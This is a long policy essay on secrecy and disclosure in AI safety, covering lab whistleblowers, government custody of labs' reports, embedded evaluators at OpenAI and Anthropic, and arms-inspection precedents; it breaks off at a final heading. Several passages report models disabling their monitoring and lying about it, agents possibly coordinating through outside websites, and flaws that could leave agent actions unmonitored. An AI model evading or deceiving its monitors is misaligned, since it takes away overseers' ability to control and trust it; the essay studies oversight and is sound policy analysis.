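1. Safety staff often see a hazard before anyone else does.
2. Their employer has commercial reasons to play it down, and internal warnings can fail.
3. Some hazards can be managed only if several companies cooperate.
4. Outsiders can't help unless staff tell them something specific.
5. Staff won't speak frankly if the company must approve or record every conversation.
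6. So safety staff must be free to talk to outside experts.

There is decent evidence for the second premise. The House Democrats' letter, citing the New York Times, describes two OpenAI employees who told executives months before the Hugging Face attack that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models in testing. Constantin reported that the executives replied that the tests had to move quickly for the models to ship on time. UA.News' *OpenAI employees warned of security gaps for years* reports that staff had also warned about weak internal security since before ChatGPT's launch in 2022. People with access to the source code could read technical details of many projects they didn't work on. OpenAI says it keeps its most sensitive work in separate, restricted stores.

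More than a dozen current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind made a similar case in a 2024 open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that AI companies have "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight", according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). They also argued that ordinary whistleblower laws don't help much, because those laws concern illegal acts and many AI risks don't involve any. SB 53 has since partly addressed this, but only for catastrophic risks.

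Balesni's project illustrates the third premise. A lab that gives up hidden reasoning on its own may fall behind rivals that don't, so each lab wants assurances from the others, and someone has to talk to those labs to get them.

The fourth premise is true but supports less than it seems to. An expert who is told what a model did can often help without learning how the lab built it. Balesni says he removed company secrets before he shared his proposal, so he evidently thought the conversation could work without them.

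The argument depends most on its fifth premise, which nobody has measured. Wang worries that employees will be too afraid to tell auditors what is going on. That is plausible after three sudden dismissals, but a researcher might speak freely over a channel that her employer has approved and can't read. The argument shows that safety staff need some contact with outsiders, but not that they should choose the person, the subject and the app on their own.

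### A hazard withheld during talks

Suppose a lab and a government are negotiating over how long officials may test a new model. A safety researcher finds that the model sometimes switches off its monitoring software and then lies about it. She hears that the lab's negotiators plan to tell the officials only after both sides have signed the agreement.

According to The Hans India, OpenAI has disclosed two cases in which its models disabled monitoring during a task. In one of them, Astra reportedly lied to the user about it. Legislators have accused labs of withholding information. In a September letter, the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) asked OpenAI when it had learned that its agents might have used outside websites to coordinate, and why it had not disclosed this. According to the Office of Congressman Greg Casar, both OpenAI and Anthropic were unwilling to give members of Congress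 information they had requested about security incidents.

In the earlier example, the two sides' limits of 14 and 30 days gave an even split of 22. If officials learn of the hazard, they may decide they need at least 25 days. An even split is then 27 or 28, and the lab loses five or six days. Its negotiators will feel that the researcher has betrayed their position, although she has not revealed their limit. The lab was gaining those days only because the officials didn't know about the hazard.

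The argument for punishing all unauthorised sharing implies that the researcher should keep quiet, but its premises fit this case badly. A rival learns very little from the fact that a model disabled its monitor. The premise that an employee may judge the situation poorly is stronger. The lead negotiator may already have told a senior official in confidence, in a compartment the researcher can't see, or the model may have disabled the monitor only in a test designed to provoke it. She should therefore ask inside the company first and set a deadline for an answer well before the signing.

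Under the argument for outside contacts, she could call an expert to help her judge whether the finding is serious. But the expert can't change the talks, so at some point she needs an authority. A newspaper would be a bad choice, because attackers would learn of the weakness in the monitoring before anyone had fixed it.

Her legal position depends partly on what the lab has told officials. SB 53 requires developers to tell California's emergency services office within 15 days if a model deceives them to get round their monitoring, outside a test meant to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. If the lab has missed that deadline, it has probably broken the law, and she can report it to the state's attorney general or a federal authority with protection against both dismissal and a trade-secret claim. The federal authority could be the agency negotiating with the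 lab. But a lab that reports to California on time may still tell the federal government nothing. That silence is usually lawful unless the company has a duty to disclose, although a false answer to a federal official's question can be a crime.

If the hazard is real but not catastrophic, and the lab has neither lied nor missed a deadline, American law gives little protection to an employee who discloses it. Neither argument works well in this case. The officials would agree to terms without knowing a fact that matters to them, and the employee who could tell them would risk her career by doing so.

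### Channels that could serve both aims

A lab could start with written rules. Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. A short document could list subjects that staff may discuss with anyone, subjects they may discuss only with approved experts, and subjects they may not discuss outside the lab without specific permission, such as training recipes and the reservation point. It should also name the permitted apps.

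OpenAI has since set up one narrow channel through agreements with METR and three other outside assessors, which it announced on 16 November. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, noted that the assessors get no access to Slack and that OpenAI limits whom they can talk to. Apollo Research, one of the four, may discuss confidential subjects only with authorised employees, and formal conversations must be recorded, according to Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026). This gives honest employees a safe way to talk, since no one can later call the channel unsanctioned. It doesn't help an employee whom OpenAI hasn't authorised, or one who fears how her boss will interpret the recording. All three dismissed researchers said the arrangement made it easy for OpenAI to hide things.

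Pre-cleared experts could fill part of that gap. The lab would vet perhaps ten people at different organisations and have them sign confidentiality agreements. Any safety employee could then consult one without telling her manager. If the lab alone chose the experts, it might pick agreeable ones, so its board or an outside body should choose some of them. An independent custodian could keep encrypted transcripts of these consultations for a few months and open them only if investigators had specific evidence of a leak. In a case like Korbak's, either side could have asked for the record. The transcripts would attract spies, so the custodian should delete them on schedule.

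SB 53 already requires the largest developers to run an anonymous process for internal reports. They must send the reporting employee monthly updates on their response and brief their officers and directors every quarter. Quarterly briefings are too slow when a negotiation will end within days. A lab could let employees mark a report as relevant to a current negotiation, which would send it to a director within a day.

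Reports to a regulator should go to an official who isn't negotiating with the lab. That official could check the hazard and tell the government's negotiators only what they need to know to set a safe testing period. The European Commission's AI Office has had an encrypted tool for anonymous reports since November 2025. But anonymity may not protect the source when only five people know about a hazard, because the regulator's first question to the lab can identify who reported it. The regulator could protect the source by requiring every frontier lab to say in writing whether any of its models has ever disabled its own monitoring.

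An independent review would also help when a lab fires safety staff for allegedly sharing secrets. A retired judge with access to the evidence could say whether the breach was serious without revealing what the employee had shared. OpenAI could have used such a review in October to support its claim of a breach, which it would not describe, and the researchers would have learned what they were accused of.

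## What governments do with a lab's secrets

Once a government has a copy of a lab's document, the lab cannot decide which officials may read it. Suppose a lab sends US testers an unreleased model and a 40-page report on how it trained the model, which safeguards outsiders have broken, and two incidents during internal tests. In the covering email, a negotiator mentions that the company would accept at most 30 days of testing.

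### Where the report goes

The first person in government to read a lab's secrets would probably work at CAISI, the US Commerce Department's testing centre. The administration has renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and has no permanent director, according to the Associated Press story in La Nación, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*.

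The centre has long shared its work inside government. In November 2024 its predecessor set up a task force on national-security testing, with members from the Pentagon, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the departments of Energy and Homeland Security. FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* reported that the centre kept the job of coordinating tests with other agencies when it became CAISI in 2025. A lab's report to civilian testers could therefore reach a military or intelligence agency without anyone breaking a rule.

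The June order on testing lets more agencies see a lab's information. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* has the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) run the review together, in consultation with Commerce and several White House advisers, and the director of the NSA decides which models it covers. Each of these bodies may keep its own copy of the report. Federal law generally forbids officials to destroy a government record just because a company asks them to, so a lab should agree in advance on what it is giving and what it is only lending. The lab could also let testers read the most sensitive pages on the lab's computers.

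Two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics worry that political appointees could alter or mute the centre's findings, while others think the centre might gain influence and money. The arrangement could also keep the public from seeing some of how the government handles labs' information, because certain White House offices, such as the National Security Council, are exempt from the Freedom of Information Act. The Act still applies to the centre's own copy of a document.

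### Terms that stay private

The testing institutes have disclosed far more about what they test than about their confidentiality terms. In August 2024, the US institute announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to models before and after release. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. In the 2024 announcement, the institute didn't explain which other agencies could read a lab's material, how long they could keep it, or what the government would owe a lab for losing any of it.

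Britain has published memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI. They are not legally binding and describe cooperation in general terms, with little about how testers must handle a particular document. The UK's AI Security Institute is part of a government department, so freedom-of-information law applies to it. That law has exemptions for information given in confidence and for commercial interests, but officials must weigh the commercial exemption against the public interest. The British and American institutes agreed in 2024 to work together on testing, so a lab that shares something with the British institute should ask whether the American one will see it.

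The labs have described some of what they give governments. In September 2025 Anthropic wrote that it had given American and British testers details of how its safeguards worked, including weaknesses it already knew about. The testers needed this information to find new weaknesses quickly, but it would be just as helpful to an attacker.

The White House has kept the text of its August framework private. It also would not say who had seen the framework or when companies would use it, Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done*. Only participating companies were to get the details, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* reported that people in the industry worried that firms left out of the briefing might avoid the reviews because they knew too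 little about them. Tucker (2026) wrote in Defense One's *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* that the process could influence how companies develop and use advanced AI.

CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that nobody has to publish the test results or even confirm that a company took part. Sam Altman volunteered that OpenAI had submitted Astra and called the process "productive".

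The order also requires limits on how officials use the models that labs submit, but it leaves the details to the framework and creates no rights that a company could enforce in court. A lab that wants a remedy needs a separate contract. It may have little power to demand one, because participation could be close to compulsory in practice, as the law-firm note in Mondaq's *New executive order sets voluntary framework for AI oversight and cybersecurity* suggested. A company that refused would risk its reputation and might attract national-security scrutiny.

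Private companies can also receive a lab's secrets. The government and the lab together choose "trusted partners", who get early access to a model so that they can protect critical infrastructure. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* described strong demand for places in the programme and confusion about it. A partner could easily be a competitor or an investor in one, so the lab will want to help decide what each partner learns.

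Keeping the tests secret makes sense, but it is much harder to see what an attacker would gain from reading the rules on who may open a lab's report.

### Who can demand a copy

Under the US Freedom of Information Act, anyone, including a rival lab, can request a federal agency's records. Exemption 4 lets the agency withhold trade secrets and confidential commercial information that it obtained from outside the federal government. For decades, courts mostly decided whether information was confidential by asking whether its release would probably cause substantial competitive harm.

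The Supreme Court rejected that test in 2019 in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*. A South Dakota newspaper had asked how much each shop took in food stamps, and a trade association for the shops fought the request. The Court held that commercial information is confidential at least where its owner customarily keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. It did not decide whether information given without that assurance could also qualify. Three justices would also have required proof of genuine harm.

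The training methods in the lab's report would easily qualify for exemption 4 if the lab had a written assurance. The sentence about 30 days probably would too, unless the company's executives had already told reporters the same thing. The exemption protects the government's own findings less. If testers discover that the model can break into a bank, the agency didn't obtain that fact from the lab, so exemption 4 covers it only as far as releasing it would reveal something the lab supplied. Officials could classify the finding or treat it as internal deliberation, but those protections exist for the government's benefit, and the lab can't insist on them.

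In 2016, Congress required agencies to release exempt information unless they can foresee harm from doing so or another law forbids its release. Judges have disagreed about what kind of harm counts for exemption 4.

The exemption only allows an agency to withhold information, but the Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose companies' confidential information without legal authority. Offenders lose their jobs and can be imprisoned for up to a year. Companies can't sue under this Act, but the Supreme Court ruled in 1979 that they can ask a court to overturn an agency's decision to release their information. Agencies normally warn a company before releasing its material, which gives the company time to object.

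Prosecutors rarely use the Trade Secrets Act. It applies mainly to federal employees, so it may not cover contractors who run an agency's tests. It also doesn't help a lab if a hacker steals its report from an agency's server.

Protected critical-infrastructure information has stronger safeguards. Under a 2002 law, a company can voluntarily give the Department of Homeland Security information about the security of systems such as power grids and ask for this protection. The public then can't obtain the information through federal or state records laws. If the company submitted it in good faith, nobody can use it directly in a civil case without the company's consent. Prosecutors can still use it, and Congress can see it.

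A finding that a model could shut down a water plant might qualify for protection, but a recipe for training models almost certainly wouldn't. Protection also depends on how the lab sends the information. If the lab emails the finding only to Commerce, the finding probably gets none.

| Who wants the report | What the agency can do | What the lab can do |
|---|---|---|
| A journalist or rival | Withhold confidential parts | Object, then sue to prevent release |
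| A congressional committee | Negotiate over access, since exemption 4 doesn't apply to Congress | Ask the committee to keep it confidential |
| A party to a lawsuit | Ask the judge to limit who may read it | Ask the judge to seal it |
| Another agency | Usually share it, unless a law or agreement forbids this | Rely on any limits it negotiated |

The last row is the easiest to overlook, because most of the law on trade secrets concerns release to outsiders.

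### Brussels asks how labs guard their models

On 2 August 2026, the European Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, and it sent its first binding requests for information later that month. According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, its technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said the Commission wanted to know how labs stop people or AI from stealing a model, including by physical means. The Commission also asked how much access labs give outside evaluators, what labs do with safety recommendations from outsiders, and how they monitor models in use.

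Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received requests of some kind. Euractiv linked that number to separate questions about copyright, so fewer companies may have had to answer about security. Virkkunen at first refused to name any of the companies, but in October she said that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese firms were among them, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic* (2026).

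A thief who obtained a lab's full answer to the European Commission would learn which defences to expect and perhaps which ones the lab hasn't finished building. But companies that ignore a request or give incomplete information face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to the lawyers' summary in Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. The Commission's AI Office may therefore now hold several labs' descriptions of their defences. Before its enforcement powers took effect, the office had 140 staff, 40 of them working on safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Some answers could also reach the EU's cybersecurity agency, which gives the Commission technical support.

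Article 78 of the AI Act requires everyone who applies the Act to respect the confidentiality of the information they obtain, including trade secrets and source code. Authorities may request only what is strictly necessary to assess risks and exercise their powers. They must protect the information with adequate cybersecurity and delete it once they no longer need it for its original purpose. These rules are clearer than anything in Trump's order. The Commission can still share confidential information with foreign regulators that have signed suitable confidentiality arrangements, and under the EU's law on public access to documents, a strong enough public interest can outweigh commercial secrecy.

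In *Secrecy Without Oversight*, the Maltese lawyer Gauci (2025) makes the opposite complaint, that Article 78 protects companies too well. He argues that a company can delay regulators by calling something a trade secret, because the Act has no detailed procedure for settling such disputes. He wants companies to justify a claim of secrecy within 30 days or let regulators examine the material in a secure facility. His point about delay is weaker now that the Commission can fine companies for ignoring a request, a power it gained a year after he wrote. But the secure facility would also help prevent theft, because officials could inspect a lab's security plans without collecting copies.

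### How governments have lost companies' information

The US government has held a similar collection of security plans and assessments of weak points, which chemical plants submitted through an online tool. The tool belonged to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which is responsible for helping others with cybersecurity. In January 2024 hackers broke into it through a flaw in a remote-access device that was exposed to the internet. CISA found no evidence that the hackers had taken anything, but it had to warn the companies that they might have.

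In 2025 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, the part of the US Treasury that supervises national banks, disclosed that hackers had been reading its officials' emails, including some about those banks' financial condition. Bloomberg reported that the hackers had seen about 150,000 messages over more than a year. They used an administrator's account that could open other people's mailboxes, and the agency's head blamed longstanding organisational weaknesses. JPMorgan Chase and BNY then sent the regulator less information electronically, so the breach also left the government less well informed.

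Two other cases involved AI companies directly, and neither involved hacking. In July 2025 Marko Elez, an employee of the Department of Government Efficiency, accidentally published a private access key for xAI on GitHub. The security journalist Brian Krebs reported that the key let anyone who found it use more than 50 of the company's models. The key didn't expose the models' weights. Software that checks files for keys before they go online could have prevented the leak.

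In the other case, the information went from the government to a lab. In the summer of 2025, CISA's acting director, Madhu Gottumukkala, put contracting documents marked "for official use only" into the public version of ChatGPT, according to Politico, and the department's security software raised alerts. Most of the department's staff couldn't use ChatGPT at work, but he had obtained an exception. CISA said he had permission and his use had been limited. None of the documents was classified, but procurement officials have reason to be uncomfortable when contract papers pass through the systems of a company that sells to the government.

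A lab that sues the government may have to put its most sensitive evidence in a sealed court filing. The lawyers in the case are barred from disclosing it, but hackers could still steal it. In August 2025 the US federal judiciary said it was tightening protection for sensitive filings after sophisticated attacks on its electronic system. Politico reported that the hackers had exploited weaknesses known since an earlier breach in 2020.

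None of these incidents is known to have exposed an unreleased frontier model, so they provide little evidence about the testing institutes' own security. But a lab's report can pass through ordinary email and court systems like the ones involved, and thieves rarely target the best-protected copy.

### Use for another purpose

Even if none of a lab's information leaks, a government can harm the lab by using that information for something the lab never agreed to. In the invented case, the testers might forward the covering email to the officials negotiating over the length of tests. Those officials would then know the lab's reservation point, even though nobody outside the government had read the email.

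Safety data can affect procurement in the same way. Claude's refusals at one agency have counted against Anthropic in court. If testers find that another lab's model refuses a tenth of military requests, a Pentagon buyer could use this to demand a discount or argue for excluding the company. Safety tests aren't bids, so the federal procurement law that restricts officials from disclosing a company's bid before they award the contract may not protect the results.

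Some officials now have overlapping roles. Emil Michael, who negotiated with Anthropic for the Pentagon, also sits on Trump's new Super Intelligence Force, according to La Nación. There is no public evidence that he has used testers' findings in contract talks, but a lab negotiating with him would still have good reason to ask what he can read.

Prosecutors might also read what labs share. The June order invites labs to share their models, and its next section directs the Attorney General to prioritise cases against anyone who uses AI, including AI agents, to break into computers. Labs' incident reports sometimes describe their own agents breaking into computers. American hacking charges generally require intent, so an accident in a test probably wouldn't lead to prosecution, but a lab's lawyers will still want to review a report before the lab sends it.

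Intelligence agencies might want the model itself. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security*, an opinion piece, argued that the reviews' real use is to give the government a head start, which could help with both cyberattacks and defence. Suppose the NSA uses a borrowed model to find 50 unknown flaws in common software. It could report all of them to the software's makers, or keep a few for breaking into foreign networks. A lab that agreed to a safety test might object to keeping flaws for that purpose, and so might its staff and foreign customers.

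Strong laws don't always prevent this kind of reuse. US tax returns have had special legal protection since the 1970s. In August 2025, the tax authorities gave the addresses of about 47,000 people to immigration officials, who had requested 1.28 million. A federal judge found in November that this was probably unlawful, although an appeals court later declined to block the agreement between the two agencies. Those taxpayers had much clearer legal protection than a lab has under Trump's order.

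### Walls and the duty to act

The simplest remedy is to let government testers read a lab's report but bar them from sharing it with the rest of government, including buyers, prosecutors and spies. Supporters expect labs to be more candid if they know they won't lose a contract for disclosing a fault. Representative Lori Trahan wants a more visible separation. She told Nolan that AI governance belongs in a civilian agency, "not buried inside the national security apparatus".

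The government can reply that it has to act on dangers it learns about. If testers discovered that a model could help an amateur make a biological weapon, they couldn't keep quiet just because the lab had submitted it under a research agreement. Excessive caution about sharing information has hampered investigators before. Before the September 2001 attacks, the FBI restricted the flow of intelligence to its criminal investigators. In August 2001, an analyst told a criminal agent that he couldn't join the search for Khalid al-Mihdhar, who became one of the hijackers. The 9/11 Commission later found that the rules had allowed more sharing than the staff involved believed.

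That reply justifies sharing a warning about the danger, but not telling a contract negotiator that the lab would accept 30 days, which protects nobody. A ban on sharing a lab's negotiating position could therefore be absolute, while a ban on sharing safety findings needs exceptions for serious hazards.

Other fields have found workable exceptions. American pilots can report safety problems to NASA in confidence, and the aviation regulator doesn't use the reports to punish them unless the reports describe an accident or a crime. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, part of the signals-intelligence agency GCHQ, has agreed not to pass information from hacked organisations to the data-protection regulator without those organisations' consent.

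In a 1992 competition case about Spanish banks, the EU's highest court held that national authorities couldn't use information the Commission had collected for another purpose as evidence. But the authorities didn't have to suffer "acute amnesia", and could consider the information when deciding whether to open their own investigation. Under this rule, a prosecutor who got a tip from the testers about an AI lab could look for independent evidence. That would reassure the lab less than if the testers told prosecutors nothing, but it would also make it hard for the lab to keep evidence out of court by confessing everything to the testers.

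The value of a wall between incident reporting and enforcement depends on how labs respond to it. In an invented example, labs voluntarily report 10 incidents a year without a wall and 40 with one. Regulators punish two cases without the wall but only one with it, because only one is serious enough for an exception. The government would lose one penalty and learn about 30 more incidents. That looks like a good trade if other labs can then fix the same faults. It looks worse where the law already requires reports, as EU law does for serious incidents, because fewer of the 30 would be new.

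Someone also has to enforce the wall around the testing team. A lab could ask for a named official who approves every transfer of information out of the team and records the reason, with a copy to an inspector general. If a hazard was urgent, the official could approve the transfer first and tell the lab afterwards. A tester could still take a job in procurement and remember what she had read. A cooling-off period before such moves would help, but the government has so few people who understand frontier models that it may not want to restrict where they work.

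### Classified warnings for labs

Governments also have information that labs need, such as which spies are trying to get into their networks. Much of it is classified, so a lab's security chief needs a clearance to receive it, and usually an approved room with controlled entry and no personal phones. The lab must then also meet the insider-threat requirements for contractors. A company normally needs a government sponsor to apply for its own clearance. Foreign ownership can delay approval, and several labs have Gulf investment funds among their shareholders. Researchers who aren't US citizens generally can't get a clearance.

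The order's classified tests create a similar problem. Officials may share their assessments with developers "as appropriate". An engineer without a clearance might learn that her model exceeds the threshold for dangerous hacking ability but not which tests it passed, so she would have to guess what to fix.

Agencies can write a version of a classified report that uncleared people may read. Intelligence officers call this a tearline, because the shareable part of a report used to sit below a line where someone could tear the page. In August 2025, Anthropic described a similar arrangement with the US National Nuclear Security Administration. The agency's experts drew up a list of signs that a conversation might concern nuclear weapons, at a level of classification that Anthropic's technical staff could read. Anthropic's engineers used the list to build a filter without needing the weapons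 secrets behind it. In early tests on artificial examples, the filter sorted harmful from harmless conversations with 96% accuracy.

A tearline works less well when the secret is about one person. Suppose an intelligence agency learns from a source abroad that a foreign service has recruited an engineer on a lab's training team. The agency tells the lab's cleared security chief, but he can't tell the engineer's manager, who has no clearance. If he dismisses the engineer right away, the foreign service may work out who the source is. He could tighten access for the whole team and search the logs for evidence he is allowed to use, but until he finds some, the engineer stays at the lab.

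## Organising secrecy in shared safety arrangements

Secrets are harder to protect in a safety arrangement among several labs and governments than when an intelligence agency warns one lab about one engineer, because there are many recipients and each may also be a competitor, a customer or a hostile power. The participants still need to share information. If a lab finds that its model hides mistakes from the people monitoring it, other labs should check their own models for the same fault. And if several labs promise not to train models with hidden reasoning, each will want to know that the others are keeping the promise.

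Neither of these requires a lab to reveal its training methods or the worst terms it would accept from a government. But the evidence about a model's behaviour is often in the same logs and code as the methods, so someone has to decide what to remove before anyone else sees it. In the autumn of 2026, labs and outside evaluators argued about who should decide.

### The talks about embedded evaluators

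In September Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company. He said they should have the right to publish key findings "without editorial control", according to Reuters. On 12 September Sam Altman promised "employee-like access" at OpenAI, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). OpenAI soon agreed that evaluators should have "editorial independence".

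On 22 September, OpenAI published seven principles for safety assessments. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that they include giving labs time to fix problems before evaluators publish them. OpenAI also wanted labs and evaluators to agree on scope and access before testing starts, and labs to be able to protect sensitive information.

Evaluators set out their own minimum conditions in a public letter signed by more than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. They asked for independent control of their findings, broad access to the labs and protection from retaliation. In a 2024 letter, a similar number of researchers had asked for much less. They mainly wanted a legal "safe harbor", so that people who tested public AI products in good faith wouldn't lose their accounts or face lawsuits, according to ReadWrite's *200 AI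 researchers urge OpenAI, Google, Meta to allow safety checks*.

In private, the labs offered less than they had pledged. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that as late as 5 October both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish. The labs feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to rivals. One of the two said the parties were discussing having lab employees watch the evaluators at work, and barring anyone embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed.

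Anthropic replied that the description did not fit all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, conclusions and publications, but it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it did not want to approve the full text of reports. Its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

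These replies leave the labs with a lot of control, because a lab that decides what counts as confidential can remove an awkward finding without claiming a right to approve the report. However, the sources were unnamed, and publicity at that moment would have helped the evaluators in the talks. Anthropic had also already named Faculty, an AI business owned by Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator, while the details of access and reporting were still open.

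An escort can stop an evaluator from photographing a screen, but staff may speak less frankly when a colleague is listening. A ban on working at two labs also has a drawback, because an evaluator who has seen only one lab can't tell which of its practices are unusual. METR made agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI that autumn, so any such ban apparently applied to individuals, not whole organisations.

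### What OpenAI agreed to in November

OpenAI's four assessors accepted different terms, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account. Transluce's staff, whom OpenAI vets but doesn't pay, have six weeks from early December to examine OpenAI's tests for behaviour such as deception. They can read the unedited reasoning of a few models, including at least one that only OpenAI's staff use.

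Transluce controls its report, with two restrictions. OpenAI can request the removal of intellectual property and other non-public information, though Transluce may say publicly if the removals meaningfully affected its conclusions. Transluce also can't publish any results about internal-only models. The second restriction may matter more, since dangerous behaviour could appear in an internal model months before the public can use it. The unredacted findings still go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which also hears disputes.

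The rules for Apollo Research cover conversations as well as documents. Under the terms that thezvi quoted, Apollo can't publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may report that it declined. If the assessors are contacted by an employee who isn't on the approved list, the assessors have to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). An employee worried about her own boss will probably not contact them under that rule. OpenAI told NPR that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluation and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees.

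OpenAI gave up some control by promising not to withhold data from Apollo merely because the data might look bad, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to publicly explain the work's conditions and limits as essential to the deal.

Apollo used that right within three weeks. In early December its head of research, Alex Meinke, complained that OpenAI was treating the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". According to Infobae, OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access. Chen said the assessors had access to the company's largest reinforcement-learning run so far, transcripts, monitors and staff, and that Apollo could ask for more. He was disappointed that Meinke had tried to influence decisions while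 the two sides were still talking.

Neither man publicly named a request that OpenAI had refused, so outsiders can't tell who is right. Nightingale, an AI safety nonprofit, expects that Apollo will probably have to report that it couldn't reach a conclusion. Chen's complaint also shows that the lab and its evaluator now bargain over access, with the press as a source of pressure, much as Anthropic and the Pentagon bargained over contract terms.

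### Six days on site

The best record of how access works in practice comes from two earlier occasions when METR and Redwood Research worked on site at OpenAI. The better-known one was their inquiry into the Hugging Face attack, which Reuters reported took six days over three visits instead of the planned two days. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had noticed gaps in the data. If they had left after two days, they would have based their report on less complete transcripts.

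Even six days was too short for people to read everything. The researchers acknowledged that they had relied heavily on AI agents to analyse the material and that the agents had much worse judgment than human researchers, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand.

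OpenAI redacted non-public information from the report. METR and Redwood also changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone after OpenAI's comments, though they said the company had removed nothing else important to their conclusions. They praised the access they eventually got, but admitted that worry about deterring developers from inviting evaluators in after serious incidents had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the report. Readers can see the redactions but not any resulting softening of the text.

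The other visit was a trial of embedded evaluation between 21 July and 11 August. METR and Redwood each sent one researcher, who saw internal code and documents. Staff accompanied the researchers on site, and their OpenAI-issued devices never left the building. The researchers still found several new weaknesses in the system that monitors OpenAI's agents, including one that could have left hundreds of an agent's actions unmonitored, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses that affected its live safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes.

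The evaluation was still useful despite the escorts and locked-down devices, but the public got much less from it than OpenAI did. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while everyone else got a broad summary. The evaluators had agreed not to independently disclose OpenAI's redactions.

### Inspectors in chemical plants and centrifuge halls

Arms inspectors have handled companies' secrets for decades. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, lets international inspectors into private chemical plants, many of which have valuable trade secrets. Under its confidentiality annex, the inspecting body may ask only for the information it needs, must classify what it receives, and must restrict it to staff who need it. Inspectors sign secrecy agreements that last until five years after they leave. But the inspecting body isn't liable for a company's losses if an inspector breaks that agreement.

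The convention also allows challenge inspections, in which one member state can demand a short-notice search of a site in another. These use managed access, which lets the host hide unrelated secrets as long as inspectors can still confirm the fact they came to check. The host may shroud equipment, log off computers, and limit sample analysis to testing for certain listed chemicals. The right to inspect is worth little if members are unwilling to use it, and in the treaty's first 25 years none requested a challenge inspection, although several accused others of serious violations.

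Worries about secrets have sometimes prevented inspection altogether. The ban on biological weapons still has no inspectors. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft system for checking compliance with it, partly because it thought inspections would put companies' confidential information at risk.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons. Centrifuge plants are especially awkward to inspect because they make reactor fuel, but their design would help someone else build a bomb. In the early 1980s the countries that owned the technology agreed to let inspectors into the centrifuge halls within two hours of a request. That gives the operator time to cover the sensitive parts, but not to rebuild pipework that was secretly set up to make weapons-grade uranium. A lab could similarly give evaluators a training log within hours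 of a request, which would leave time to hide a few settings but not to invent a new log.

Inspectors learn little about undeclared places by visiting declared ones. Before 1991 IAEA inspectors regularly visited declared buildings at Tuwaitha in Iraq while Iraq pursued a weapons programme elsewhere, including in other buildings on the same site. After this failure the agency obtained wider powers under a 1997 protocol. The host may still use managed access, but this must not prevent inspectors from establishing that nothing is undeclared. An AI evaluator who may study only one training run has roughly the powers the agency had in Iraq before 1991.

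Delaying an inspection can also give the inspected party time to remove evidence. In 2003 Iran kept the International Atomic Energy Agency waiting for months to take samples at a workshop in Tehran, and renovated the building in the meantime. The samples still showed traces of enriched uranium. AI evaluators can't count on finding such traces, because a deleted log may leave none.

Inspectors can be a security risk. American newspapers reported in 1999 that US intelligence had used the United Nations inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on the Iraqi government, which made Iraq's long-standing complaint that the inspectors were spies much harder to dismiss. The IAEA's confidential reports on Iran have also regularly reached news agencies within hours of going to member states. A lab that asks where an evaluator's notes will end up may therefore be worried about spying or leaks, rather than trying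 to hide a danger.

### Red light, green light

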